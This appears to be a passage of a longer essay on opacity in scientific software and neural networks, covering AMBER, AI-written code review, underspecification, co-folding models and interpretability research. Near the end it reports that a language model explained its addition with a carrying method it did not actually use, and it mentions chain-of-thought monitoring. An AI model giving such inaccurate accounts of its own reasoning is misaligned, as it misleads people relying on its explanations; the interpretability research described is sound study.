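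Publishing code removes the secrecy, but the code can still be hard to understand. During the same argument, a student named Fernandes asked who would want to read through 350,000 lines of someone else's program. A few years later, Hinsen wrote his own version of AMBER, a popular force field for proteins and other biological molecules. He had access to readable code, but the published description and parameter files were not enough, so he ran tests on other programs and asked questions on mailing lists. He discovered that AMBER's energy depends on the order in which a file lists the atoms.

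This makes no physical sense, since the order of a list has no effect on a molecule. Hinsen suspects someone chose it because it was easier to program. He knows of no paper or manual that mentions it, and many of his colleagues did not believe him until they had checked. The effect on a single energy calculation is very small, but simulations of moving molecules can amplify small differences, and nobody has tested whether the effect matters in every use.

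Most of the opacity in these disputes was avoidable. Vendors could have released their code, and developers could have kept the parameters in separate files, as one participant suggested. Hinsen proposes that scientists publish force fields in a notation that both people and computers can read, so that reviewers could spot something like AMBER's dependence on the order of the atoms. Someone would still have to read the notation, and a force field with thousands of parameters would take a long time to understand.

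### Code written by AI

Naur assumed that programmers build a program's theory as they write it. If an AI system writes the code, a developer may have a working program without ever having formed its theory. She then has to acquire the theory by reading the code, testing it or asking questions.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026 came from its AI model, Claude, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic sells Claude and produced these figures itself, and it warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. The volume still matters for understanding, because an engineer who wanted to read all the code she added would have eight times as much to read, whatever its quality.

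Many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025, whether because it was harder to understand and build on or for other reasons, and about as good by mid-2026, though they did not all agree. These opinions concern whether an engineer could understand the code by studying it, and are little evidence of how often anyone studies it. One employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

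*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this checking people still did at a customer-support software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it takes effect. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, and the average output per active developer had roughly doubled.

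The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with comments from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But He and colleagues did not measure whether developers understood the code, and Naur's dead programs can run without trouble until someone needs to change them. Developers learn about code they did not write partly by reviewing it, so a decline in human review probably means that fewer people know how each part works.

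In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested developers' understanding in a randomized experiment. They gave 52 mostly junior developers two programming tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. All then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored about 50% on average, compared with about two-thirds for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

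Quiz scores seemed to depend on how developers used the assistant. Anthropic's summary of the experiment reports an average of 39% for four people who let the AI write everything, 65% for seven who asked it only about concepts, and 86% for two who had it write the code and then asked it to explain. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so better or more curious programmers may have asked more questions. The quiz also came straight after the task and covered a small amount of unfamiliar code, so it cannot show how well an experienced team would understand a large program after working on it with AI for years.

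Other evidence is more favourable to AI. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment that found no disadvantage when developers later had to extend code that others had written with AI. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports a survey of practitioners in which 64.2% named reduced understanding of generated code as a challenge, but the same share reported significant learning benefits. Respondents also mentioned help with understanding code as one of the main gains. An AI system might therefore help a new team with an old program by answering questions about code that nobody on the team wrote. It has no access to reasons the original programmers never recorded, though it may offer a plausible guess.

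None of these studies examined scientific simulations or data-analysis packages, and their results may not carry over. A company selling customer-support software will probably hear from customers when a feature breaks. A scientist often has no test oracle, so she depends more on knowing what her program assumes. If an AI wrote her a force field whose results, like AMBER's, depended on the order in which the atoms were listed, the program would run and give believable energies, and she would have no particular reason to try another order.

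## Why can the builders of a neural network not say what it has learned?

The builders of a neural network write the program that trains it, but they do not write the rule that the trained network follows. A large network may have billions of weights, and its builders can read every one and still not know what the network has learned from its data.

### What developers choose and what training sets

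Before training a network, developers make four main choices:

- The architecture is the arrangement of units and connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights of its connections, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum.
- The data are the examples the network learns from, such as photographs of animals together with the animals' names.
- The objective is usually to minimize a number called the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers.
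- The optimizer is the procedure that changes the weights. Most optimizers are versions of gradient descent.

The training program then sets the weights:

1. It gives every weight a random starting value.
2. It runs the network on one or more examples and calculates the loss.
3. For each weight, it calculates how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly and the others stayed the same. The list of all these slopes is the gradient.
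4. It changes each weight *w* a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The new value is *w* − ε × (slope for *w*), where ε is a small number that the developers choose.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times.

Developers then test the network on examples they held back. If it does badly, they change some of their choices and train it again.

Climate modellers also tune parameters to fit observations, but each parameter has a meaning, such as the humidity at which clouds begin to form. Nobody assigns meanings to a network's weights in advance. The optimizer adjusts them only to lower the loss.

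### A network with two weights

Suppose a network has two inputs, two weights and the output

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂.

The only training example is *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, with a correct answer of 2. If the loss is the square of the error, it equals

(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 2)².

The slope is 2(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 2) for both weights, so every step changes both by the same amount, and the difference between them stays as it was at the start.

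Let ε be 0.1 and both weights start at 0. The slope is −4, so each weight rises to 0.4, then to 0.64 after the next step. The error shrinks by 40% at every step, and the weights approach (1, 1). If they start at (1.5, −0.5) instead, they move to (1.7, −0.3) and approach (2, 0). Both networks fit the training example perfectly, but on the input (1, 0), the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 2.

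Both training runs used the same data, architecture, objective and optimizer. Only the starting weights differed, and developers normally set those at random. They can record the random values and repeat the training exactly, but this reproduces the network without showing what it has learned.

The difference could matter in practice. Suppose the inputs are readings from two thermometers that agreed on every day in the data. One network uses both equally, while the other uses only the first. Testing the networks on more days when the thermometers agree will not reveal this difference, and nobody may notice it until a thermometer breaks.

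Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification. The data and the objective allow several solutions that all pass the same tests. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe it as a challenge to the credibility of the field's methods. The brain-imaging network FastSurfer is probably an example, since versions of it that were about equally good drew different boundaries.

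More varied data can rule out some solutions. A single day on which the thermometers disagreed would leave only one solution for the two-weight network. A large network needs far more examples, and its developers may not know which ones are missing. However, networks with different weights can still give the same answers. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output.

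### How a network learns and what it has learned

Doboszewski and Elder summarize two ways philosophers have separated the difficulty of understanding a neural network's training from the difficulty of understanding the result. Boge distinguishes opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it learns. Søgaard distinguishes training-opacity, or not understanding why the training data led to particular weights, from inference-opacity, or not understanding why the network gives a particular output for a particular input.

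The developer of a large neural network usually knows exactly how each training step changes the weights, but not what patterns in the world the weights have come to represent. It is also possible to know what a network has learned without knowing how it learned it. For example, someone who knows nothing about gradient descent can see from the weights (2, 0) that a network doubles its first input.

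Training can also be easy to understand when inference is not. Suppose a spam filter counts how often each of a million words appears in spam and in other email, and uses those counts to judge new messages. Nobody could combine all the counts for a long message in their head, but anyone can check the counts for a single word by recounting it in the training emails. Nobody can check a single weight in a neural network this way, because each training step changed it by an amount that depended on the other weights.

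Boge's question about what a network has learned is broader than Søgaard's question about a particular output. A researcher might find that a network classified a scan as abnormal because of a bright patch in one corner. This explains the output, but she may still not know what the patch corresponds to in the patient's body, or what else the network would classify as abnormal.

### Is training too complex to understand?

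Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that training is opaque because it is a complex system, like the weather or a population of predators and prey. Developers have the code, the data and the exact rule for changing the weights, so secrecy cannot be the reason. Stein and Raidl instead blame three properties of training:

- The result can depend strongly on how developers choose the starting weights.
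- There is feedback, because all the weights together determine the gradient, and the gradient then changes each weight.
- The result depends on the training data, including their order.

They conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because a network without these properties would learn in a fundamentally different way.

The two-weight network has feedback, since each weight affects the slope for both. But a developer can still predict exactly how training will go, because after *n* steps the error is (1 − 4ε)^*n* times its starting value. Feedback alone therefore does not make training opaque. The size of real networks and the nonlinear functions they apply in their units must matter too.

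Underspecification also does not require small differences to grow. If the two-weight network starts at (0.01, 0) instead of (0, 0), it ends at (1.005, 0.995) instead of (1, 1), so the gap does not widen. The two networks may still give different outputs for new inputs because both solutions fit the data.

Stein and Raidl cite experiments on the effect of starting weights, in which researchers drew the weights from different probability distributions. In 2010, Glorot and Bengio found differences in test error of up to about 12 percentage points. In 2015, He and colleagues trained a network successfully with one distribution but not with another. This work also helped researchers understand training. Glorot and Bengio traced part of the difficulty in training to units whose function had a slope close to zero for the inputs they received, so the weights barely changed. Both teams then derived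 better distributions mathematically, and developers still use them.

Koh and Liang changed one training image too slightly for a person to see, and the retrained network reversed its answers on 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl point out that nobody could have foreseen this by looking at the image. But Koh and Liang had chosen the change by calculating its effect in advance, so researchers could predict the result mathematically.

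Stein and Raidl deny that opacity is a matter of "lack of access or cognitive limitation". They are right about access, but their own account of understanding depends on cognitive limits. They say a researcher has practical understanding of training if she can foresee its general results without exact calculation, and whether she can do so depends on what people can work out in their heads.

Developers can have full access to the training process and still not understand it. They often choose settings by trial and error, and some general claims about training have failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. Even so, researchers can study a finished network without knowing how training produced it, as they do in interpretability research.

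### What developers can say about a weather model

GraphCast is a neural network for weather forecasting that Google DeepMind published in 2023. It has about 37 million weights. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours earlier, and it repeats this step to make longer forecasts. Its developers trained it on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2017, with a weighted average of squared errors as the loss.

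They can explain some of its behaviour from these choices, such as why its forecasts become blurred several days ahead. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two places, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is a storm of half strength in both, which will certainly be wrong.

The builders of a neural network cannot explain most of its individual errors this way. Climate modellers traced the error in CESM2 partly by swapping its cloud formulas, but GraphCast has no such formulas. If it puts a storm in the wrong place, its developers can list every multiplication behind the forecast, but they may not be able to explain why those calculations misplaced the storm.

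### Have protein models learned physics?

AlphaFold 3, also from Google DeepMind, is a co-folding model, meaning it predicts the shape of a protein together with the position of any ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to it. The model starts from the sequence of amino acids that make up the protein. It looks up related sequences from other proteins and aligns them. It then gives the atoms random positions and moves them step by step into a likely structure.

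The developers of AlphaFold 3 can state, for example, that its training structures date from before October 2021. But they cannot read from its weights whether it has learned why molecules attract and repel one another, or only where ligands usually sit in proteins of a given kind. On familiar proteins, either kind of learning would give the same answer.

*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) looked for cases in which the two would give different answers. It tested the co-folding models AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Its main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in a pocket called the binding site.

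The researchers found the 11 amino acids whose side chains came within 3.5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of the ATP, then replaced all 11 in three ways. The first version used glycine, which has almost no side chain, to remove most of what holds the ATP. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket. The third replaced each amino acid with one that differed greatly from it in size and polarity.

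They measured each prediction by its root-mean-square deviation from the real structure,

√((*d*₁² + … + *d*ₙ²)/*n*),

where *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the distances between the predicted and real positions of the ligand's *n* atoms. Researchers usually count a prediction as correct if this is below 2 ångströms. For the unaltered protein, it ranged from 0.2 with AlphaFold 3 to 2.2 with RoseTTAFold All-Atom.

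To check what should happen physically, Masters and colleagues also simulated the movement of the atoms and estimated the probability that ATP would stay bound.

| Version of CDK2 | Where the models put the ATP | Probability of binding in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | In the binding site | 61% |
| Glycine | In the binding site, in much the same position | 42% |
| Phenylalanine | In or near the site, and entirely inside it with two of the models | 0% |
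| Dissimilar amino acids | In the original binding site | 0% |

Several of the predictions for the phenylalanine and dissimilar versions had atoms that overlapped, which is physically impossible.

The training data for all four models included CDK2 with ATP, so the researchers repeated the test on a structure that was in none of the training sets, the protein MEK1 with a drug-like ligand. Three of the models put the ligand in nearly the right place for the unaltered protein and kept it there after every alteration. RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed even on the unaltered protein.

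They then tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 proteins with ligands. After each kind of alteration, more than half of the ligands that the model had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. The model's confidence score was not a reliable sign of these errors. When the score was above 80 out of 100, between 42% and 52% of the ligands were still within 2 ångströms of their original position, compared with 78% for unaltered proteins.

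### What the altered binding sites show

The glycine result is weaker evidence than the results of the other two alterations. ATP still bound 42% of the time in the glycine simulation, so a model that leaves it in place is not clearly wrong. ATP did not bind in the simulations of the other two, so those results show that the predictions often do not depend on the amino acids around the ligand in the way that real binding does.

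The models may have learned some physics. Masters and colleagues altered the ligands, for example by replacing ATP's negatively charged part with positively charged groups. Once the ligand had three positive charges, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out of the binding site, as repulsion would suggest. RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 hardly moved it.

A prediction that changes in the right direction doesn't prove that the model has learned physics either. When the researchers added chemical groups to glucose that weakened its binding, Chai-1 placed the glucose outside the binding pocket after the first addition, and they counted this as the expected response. But in their own simulation, the glucose still bound 81% of the time after the first addition, and binding collapsed only after the second.

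The simulation is also a model, with its own force field, and nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) fills part of this gap by comparing predictions with changes in shape measured in experiments. AlphaFold 3 and the newer Boltz-2 both had limited accuracy, especially for mutations with large effects.

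Masters and colleagues suggest that the alignment is the cause. Changing 11 amino acids probably doesn't change which related proteins the search finds, so much of the model's input stays the same. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick found some support for this in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026). They replaced amino acids in 200 proteins with ones chosen to disrupt the structure. Even with 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average predicted the same overall fold for proteins with a single chain. ESMFold, which uses no alignment, changed its predictions after far fewer replacements.

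But ESMFold also differs from AlphaFold 3 in how its developers trained it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the alignment. Feldman and colleagues list other possible causes: an architecture that favours structures close to those in the training data, training data that contain almost no unstable proteins, or a model that responds only once the changes become large enough. They could not decide between these explanations. AlphaFold 3's own developers may know more, but settling the question would probably require new experiments, such as training a version on unstable proteins.

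### More than memory, less than physics

Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested whether co-folding models only remember ligands from their training data, which should make them do badly on new ones. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* used 489 previously unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands correctly, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and a conventional docking program, which scores possible positions with approximate physics, placed 40%. AlphaFold 3 did about as well on ligands unlike any in its training data as on familiar ones.

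This is good evidence that the model does more than recall individual ligands. But the ligands all bind in the same part of Mac1, and up to 326 of the team's earlier molecules were in public databases before the models' training cutoffs. The model may have learned how ligands generally fit this pocket without learning what would happen if the pocket changed. In 20 of the new structures, a loop of the protein had swung open by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 missed this movement in all 20.

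Boltz-2 can also predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. *BoltzOmics* reports that these predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 to 0.60 with experiments on mutated proteins, compared with about 0.75 for unmutated ones. Docking programs reached only 0.36 to 0.40 on the mutated proteins. Some of the correlation could come from differences between the drugs, so these figures do not show how well Boltz-2 predicts the effect of a mutation.

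Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, looked for signs of both physics and memorization in Boltz-2 by sampling many possible structures for each protein, including rare ones. In the protein Src, the parts that varied most across the samples were largely those that differ between its inactive and active forms. This suggests that the model has learned something about how Src moves, although its training data probably included both forms. In experiments, the tiny protein chignolin is unfolded about 45% of the time, but Boltz-2 gave the unfolded state a probability of only 0.0025%.

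Hasyim also returned to the MEK1 structure that Masters and colleagues had used. Boltz-2 put the ligand in its real position 92% of the time, but this structure was available before the model's training cutoff, so the model may have memorized the position. In most of the remaining cases, one ring of the ligand was turned. No experiment has shown the ligand in that position, and it was not stable in a force-field calculation. Hasyim noticed that in two thirds of the known structures of MEK1 with molecules related to ATP, a similar chemical group occupies the same place as the one on the turned ring. Boltz-2 may have applied that pattern to a ligand it does not fit. Researchers could test this by retraining the model without those structures and checking whether the turned ring disappears.

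## How much of a neural network can interpretability research explain?

Interpretability researchers try to explain a trained model's behaviour in terms people can understand. They have explained a few very small neural networks almost completely, and have partly explained some individual answers from large ones.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". When a model summarizes a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose certain words or why it sometimes makes a mistake. Amodei called this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, because ordinary software does what a person specifically programmed it to do. That overstates the contrast, because ordinary software can also behave in ways nobody intended. An outdated limit on ice crystals distorted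 the results of the climate model CESM2, and its developers took years to discover the problem. But they could look for the cause in source code that people had written for specific purposes, and a trained network has no such code.

### Debugging a program that nobody wrote

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that seeks the internal computation behind a behaviour and tests it by intervening on it. The work resembles debugging, in which a programmer usually does the following:

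1. She finds the variables that matter. In a climate model, one of them might have a name like "ice_crystal_limit". The corresponding quantities in a network are its activations, the numbers that its units pass on during a run. They have no names, so a researcher has to discover which of them stand for something.
2. She traces how one variable affects the next. The weights of a network contain this information, but a large network has billions of them.
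3. She changes a variable, runs the program again and watches the result. A researcher can likewise set an activation to zero, or replace it with its value from another input.

The third step is often easier with a network than with a climate model, because a run may take only seconds. The first step is much harder. A programmer working on a climate model can read the comments in the code and knows roughly what each part is for. A network's objective specifies which outputs are good but not how to produce them, so a researcher who finds a strange mechanism has no intended design to compare it with. Asking the original team, as the programmers in Naur's examples could, would not help either, because nobody ever had a theory of the program.

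### A network that learned to add

The clearest success concerns a network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 "modulo 113", which means subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It learned to answer nearly all the others correctly, and the researchers tried to find out how.

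They found that the network treats addition as rotation. Imagine the numbers 0 to 112 arranged around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The network uses several such circles, and on each one a step from one number to the next turns through the angle

*w* = 2π*k*/113,

where *k* is a whole number that differs from circle to circle. To add *a* and *b*, the network does the following:

1. It converts *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on the circle, and does the same for *b*.
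2. It combines them into the coordinates of the sum, using the rules cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).
3. For every possible answer *c*, it calculates the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), again from sines and cosines it already has.
4. It adds up the scores from five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and gives the answer with the highest total.

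The total is highest for the right answer because *a* + *b* − *c* is then either 0 or 113. A rotation of 113 steps is *k* full turns, so the cosine is 1 on every circle and the total is 5. For a wrong answer, the number of steps is not a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime, the rotation is not a whole number of turns on any circle, and every cosine is less than 1.

One circle would therefore be enough if the network calculated perfectly, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. On the circle with *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is only 1/113 of a turn from the right one, and its cosine is 0.998. On the other four circles, its cosines are about −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42, so its total is only 1.4. If all five circles count equally, no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6, so small errors in the calculation don't change the network's answer.

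### How good is the evidence?

Nanda and colleagues first saw signs of this method in the network's weights. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, and found that only a handful of frequencies had more than negligible strength. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

They then removed each of the five frequencies from the scores, which made the network's performance much worse. Removing everything else improved it, cutting the loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the network's main layer with simple formulas based on a single frequency each, and the accuracy did not change. The other 79 units did not fit such formulas as well, so the explanation is nearly but not fully complete.

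The explanation also showed that the network had begun learning the rule before this was visible in its answers. The network quickly learned the right answers for the pairs it trained on, but it did badly on the others for about 10,000 passes through the data. Then it improved suddenly, which researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do at each stage of training with only the five key frequencies, and without them. They found that the rotation method began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before it improved the answers to new pairs. The sudden improvement came later, while training was removing the memorized answers. Training penalized large weights, and the rotation method needed smaller weights than memorization did.

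The task was unusually favourable for analysis because the researchers could run the network on every possible input, and the rule it had learned uses mathematics that people already knew. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work, and the researchers acknowledge that larger models use more mechanisms, and bigger ones, for much harder tasks.

### Same task, different algorithm

Another network can learn the same task in a different way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add modulo 59. Some used the rotation method, which they call the Clock. Others used a method they call the Pizza, which also puts the numbers on circles but then takes the point halfway between *a* and *b*. The coordinates of this point are

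cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

The part in the second bracket depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, and the network only has to determine which line, much as someone might work out which slice of a pizza an olive is on. Its score for an answer *c* is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

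The method's weakness is the first factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates for this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. It answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly when the researchers left it only one circle, and 91.4% when they left it three.

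To tell the methods apart, Zhong and colleagues isolated each circle and compared the network's scores with both formulas. In one network, the Pizza formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75%. That network differed from a Clock network mainly in its attention, the part of a transformer that moves information from one word or number to another. The Clock method has to multiply numbers that depend on *a* by numbers that depend on *b*. Normal attention can do this, but the researchers had fixed the Pizza network's attention so that it could not. The Pizza method needs only an absolute value, which ordinary units calculate easily.

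Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others used methods that did not involve circles. A good Clock and a good Pizza both give correct answers, so checking the answers cannot distinguish them. An explanation of one network therefore may not apply to another that does the same task. If researchers worked out how AlphaFold 3 places a ligand, they would still have to check whether Chai-1 does it the same way.

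How different the two methods are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm underlies such networks. Both formulas contain the term cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so a scientist who wants to know what rule the network follows could treat the methods as one. The difference matters for predicting the network's mistakes, because only the Pizza method has trouble with opposite numbers.

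### Finding the variables in a large model

Most individual units in a language model respond to many unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations.

A network with only two units can represent three concepts by using the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in directions 120 degrees apart. The first unit responds to all three concepts, so its activation is hard to interpret by itself. But a later part of the network can multiply the two activations by the numbers for one concept and add the results. The sum is 1 if that concept is present and −0.5 if one of the others is, and units that turn negative numbers into zero can remove the −0.5. The method works as long as few concepts are present at once.

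Researchers try to recover the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first:

1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations *x* in one layer.
2. The autoencoder converts *x* into the strengths *f*₁ to *f*ₙ of a much larger number of features. None of the strengths can be negative.
3. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features. The result is x̂.
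4. Training minimizes ‖*x* − x̂‖² + λ(*f*₁ + … + *f*ₙ). The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, so that only a few are active at a time.
5. Researchers look at the passages of text for which a feature is strongest, and give it a label. An AI system can do much of this labelling.
6. They strengthen or weaken the feature and watch what the model does.

Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One represented "genres of music that express discontent". When Anthropic strengthened the model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, its replies mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them.

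### Are features the model's real variables?

By 2025, many researchers had documented shortcomings in sparse methods of this kind. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes two. In feature splitting, a concept breaks up into many narrower ones. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that a model completed with the word "during", expecting some feature to be active for all of them, but none was. Features also tended to become narrower as their number increased. In feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that belong to a general one. For example, a feature for American cities can end up excluding New York and Los Angeles.

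The features that researchers find in a network depend partly on their own choices, such as how many features to allow and how heavily to penalize active ones. Ordinary code, by contrast, has the same variables whichever debugger a programmer uses.

Researchers can also label features wrongly. Ameisen and colleagues studied features for addition, where they could check each one against every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they had made many mistakes when labelling the features from examples of text alone. For example, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because a 5 so often followed in the text, when the feature actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Researchers can't run the same check on a feature for hesitation or discontent.

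### Tracing a single answer

Features are only the variables. To see how a model gets from a question to an answer, Anthropic's researchers use attribution graphs, which show how the features affect one another on one particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build them as follows:

1. They train a replacement for part of the model. Like a sparse autoencoder, it consists of features that are rarely active, but it learns to predict what the model's layers will output instead of rebuilding the activations it receives.
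2. For the prompt they want to study, they add whatever corrections the replacement needs to match the original exactly. They also fix the attention at the values it had in the original.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is *a* × *w*, where *a* is the activity of the earlier feature and *w* is the strength of the connection.
4. They remove the features and connections that matter least to the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.
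5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. They go back to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group, and check whether the effects match the graph.

The last step is essential because the replacement could reach the same answers in a different way from the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The researchers asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and put in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, though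 the graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

When the same model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the answer is near 92. Another set uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the answer ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is correct.

Interventions mostly confirm this. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The answer was still about the right size, but its last digit was now that of 9 plus 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The explanation is right in outline but does not predict every result.

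The researchers also asked the model how it had reached 95. Its answer described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. A scientist who asks a language model how it obtained a result may therefore get a plausible description of a method the model did not use.

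The features for last digits were also active in unexpected places, which studying only sums would not have revealed. In a list of references, the model had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active, apparently because the model added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, to get 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

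### Three quarters of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their rough impression, and it would depend on which prompts they chose. The published examples come from that quarter, and even there they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

One cause of failure is that the graphs take the model's attention as given, without explaining it. The model correctly chose answer B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that a feature marking B as the correct answer led to this choice, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. Anthropic's researchers have since developed a way to include some of the missing information about attention.

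Another cause is the corrections that make the replacement model match the original. These appear in the graph as "error nodes", which affect later features but are themselves unexplained. When the model refused a deliberately garbled request to write malicious software, the researchers could not trace why, because nearly all the graph's nodes at the garbled words were error nodes. In the largest replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average reconstruction error was about 22%.

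The method is also slow. A trained researcher usually needs an hour or two to understand one graph, and more time to test it. Explaining how a language model had sorted 10,000 abstracts would take a researcher at least 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, even if every graph were clear.

### What a model could put into words

Newer research focuses on a smaller and more useful part of the computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (July 2026), covers the concepts that a model could mention, whether or not it does.

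Researchers use a tool called the Jacobian lens to find representations inside a language model. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, each showing how much one output would change if one activation rose slightly. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), the lens averages an activation's effect on the model's later outputs across many contexts. An activation that tends to make the model say "Texas" at some point, even if not as the next word, would count as representing Texas. The researchers call the set of representations found this way the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places it in a band of the model's intermediate layers.

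The paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of the human brain. According to that theory, people can report and reason with only a small part of what their brains are doing. Most of the model's processing likewise lies outside the J-space. If the comparison holds, the lens could show an intermediate step, such as Texas in the example above, but much of the processing that led to it would remain hidden. An average over many contexts could also miss an effect that occurs in only a few.

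### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it is far quicker than tracing features, and AI companies use automatic monitors to check it for signs of trouble. The reasoning is not a record of the computation, as the example of 36 and 59 suggests, but it can still be informative on a long task because the model uses what it has written to work out what to do next.

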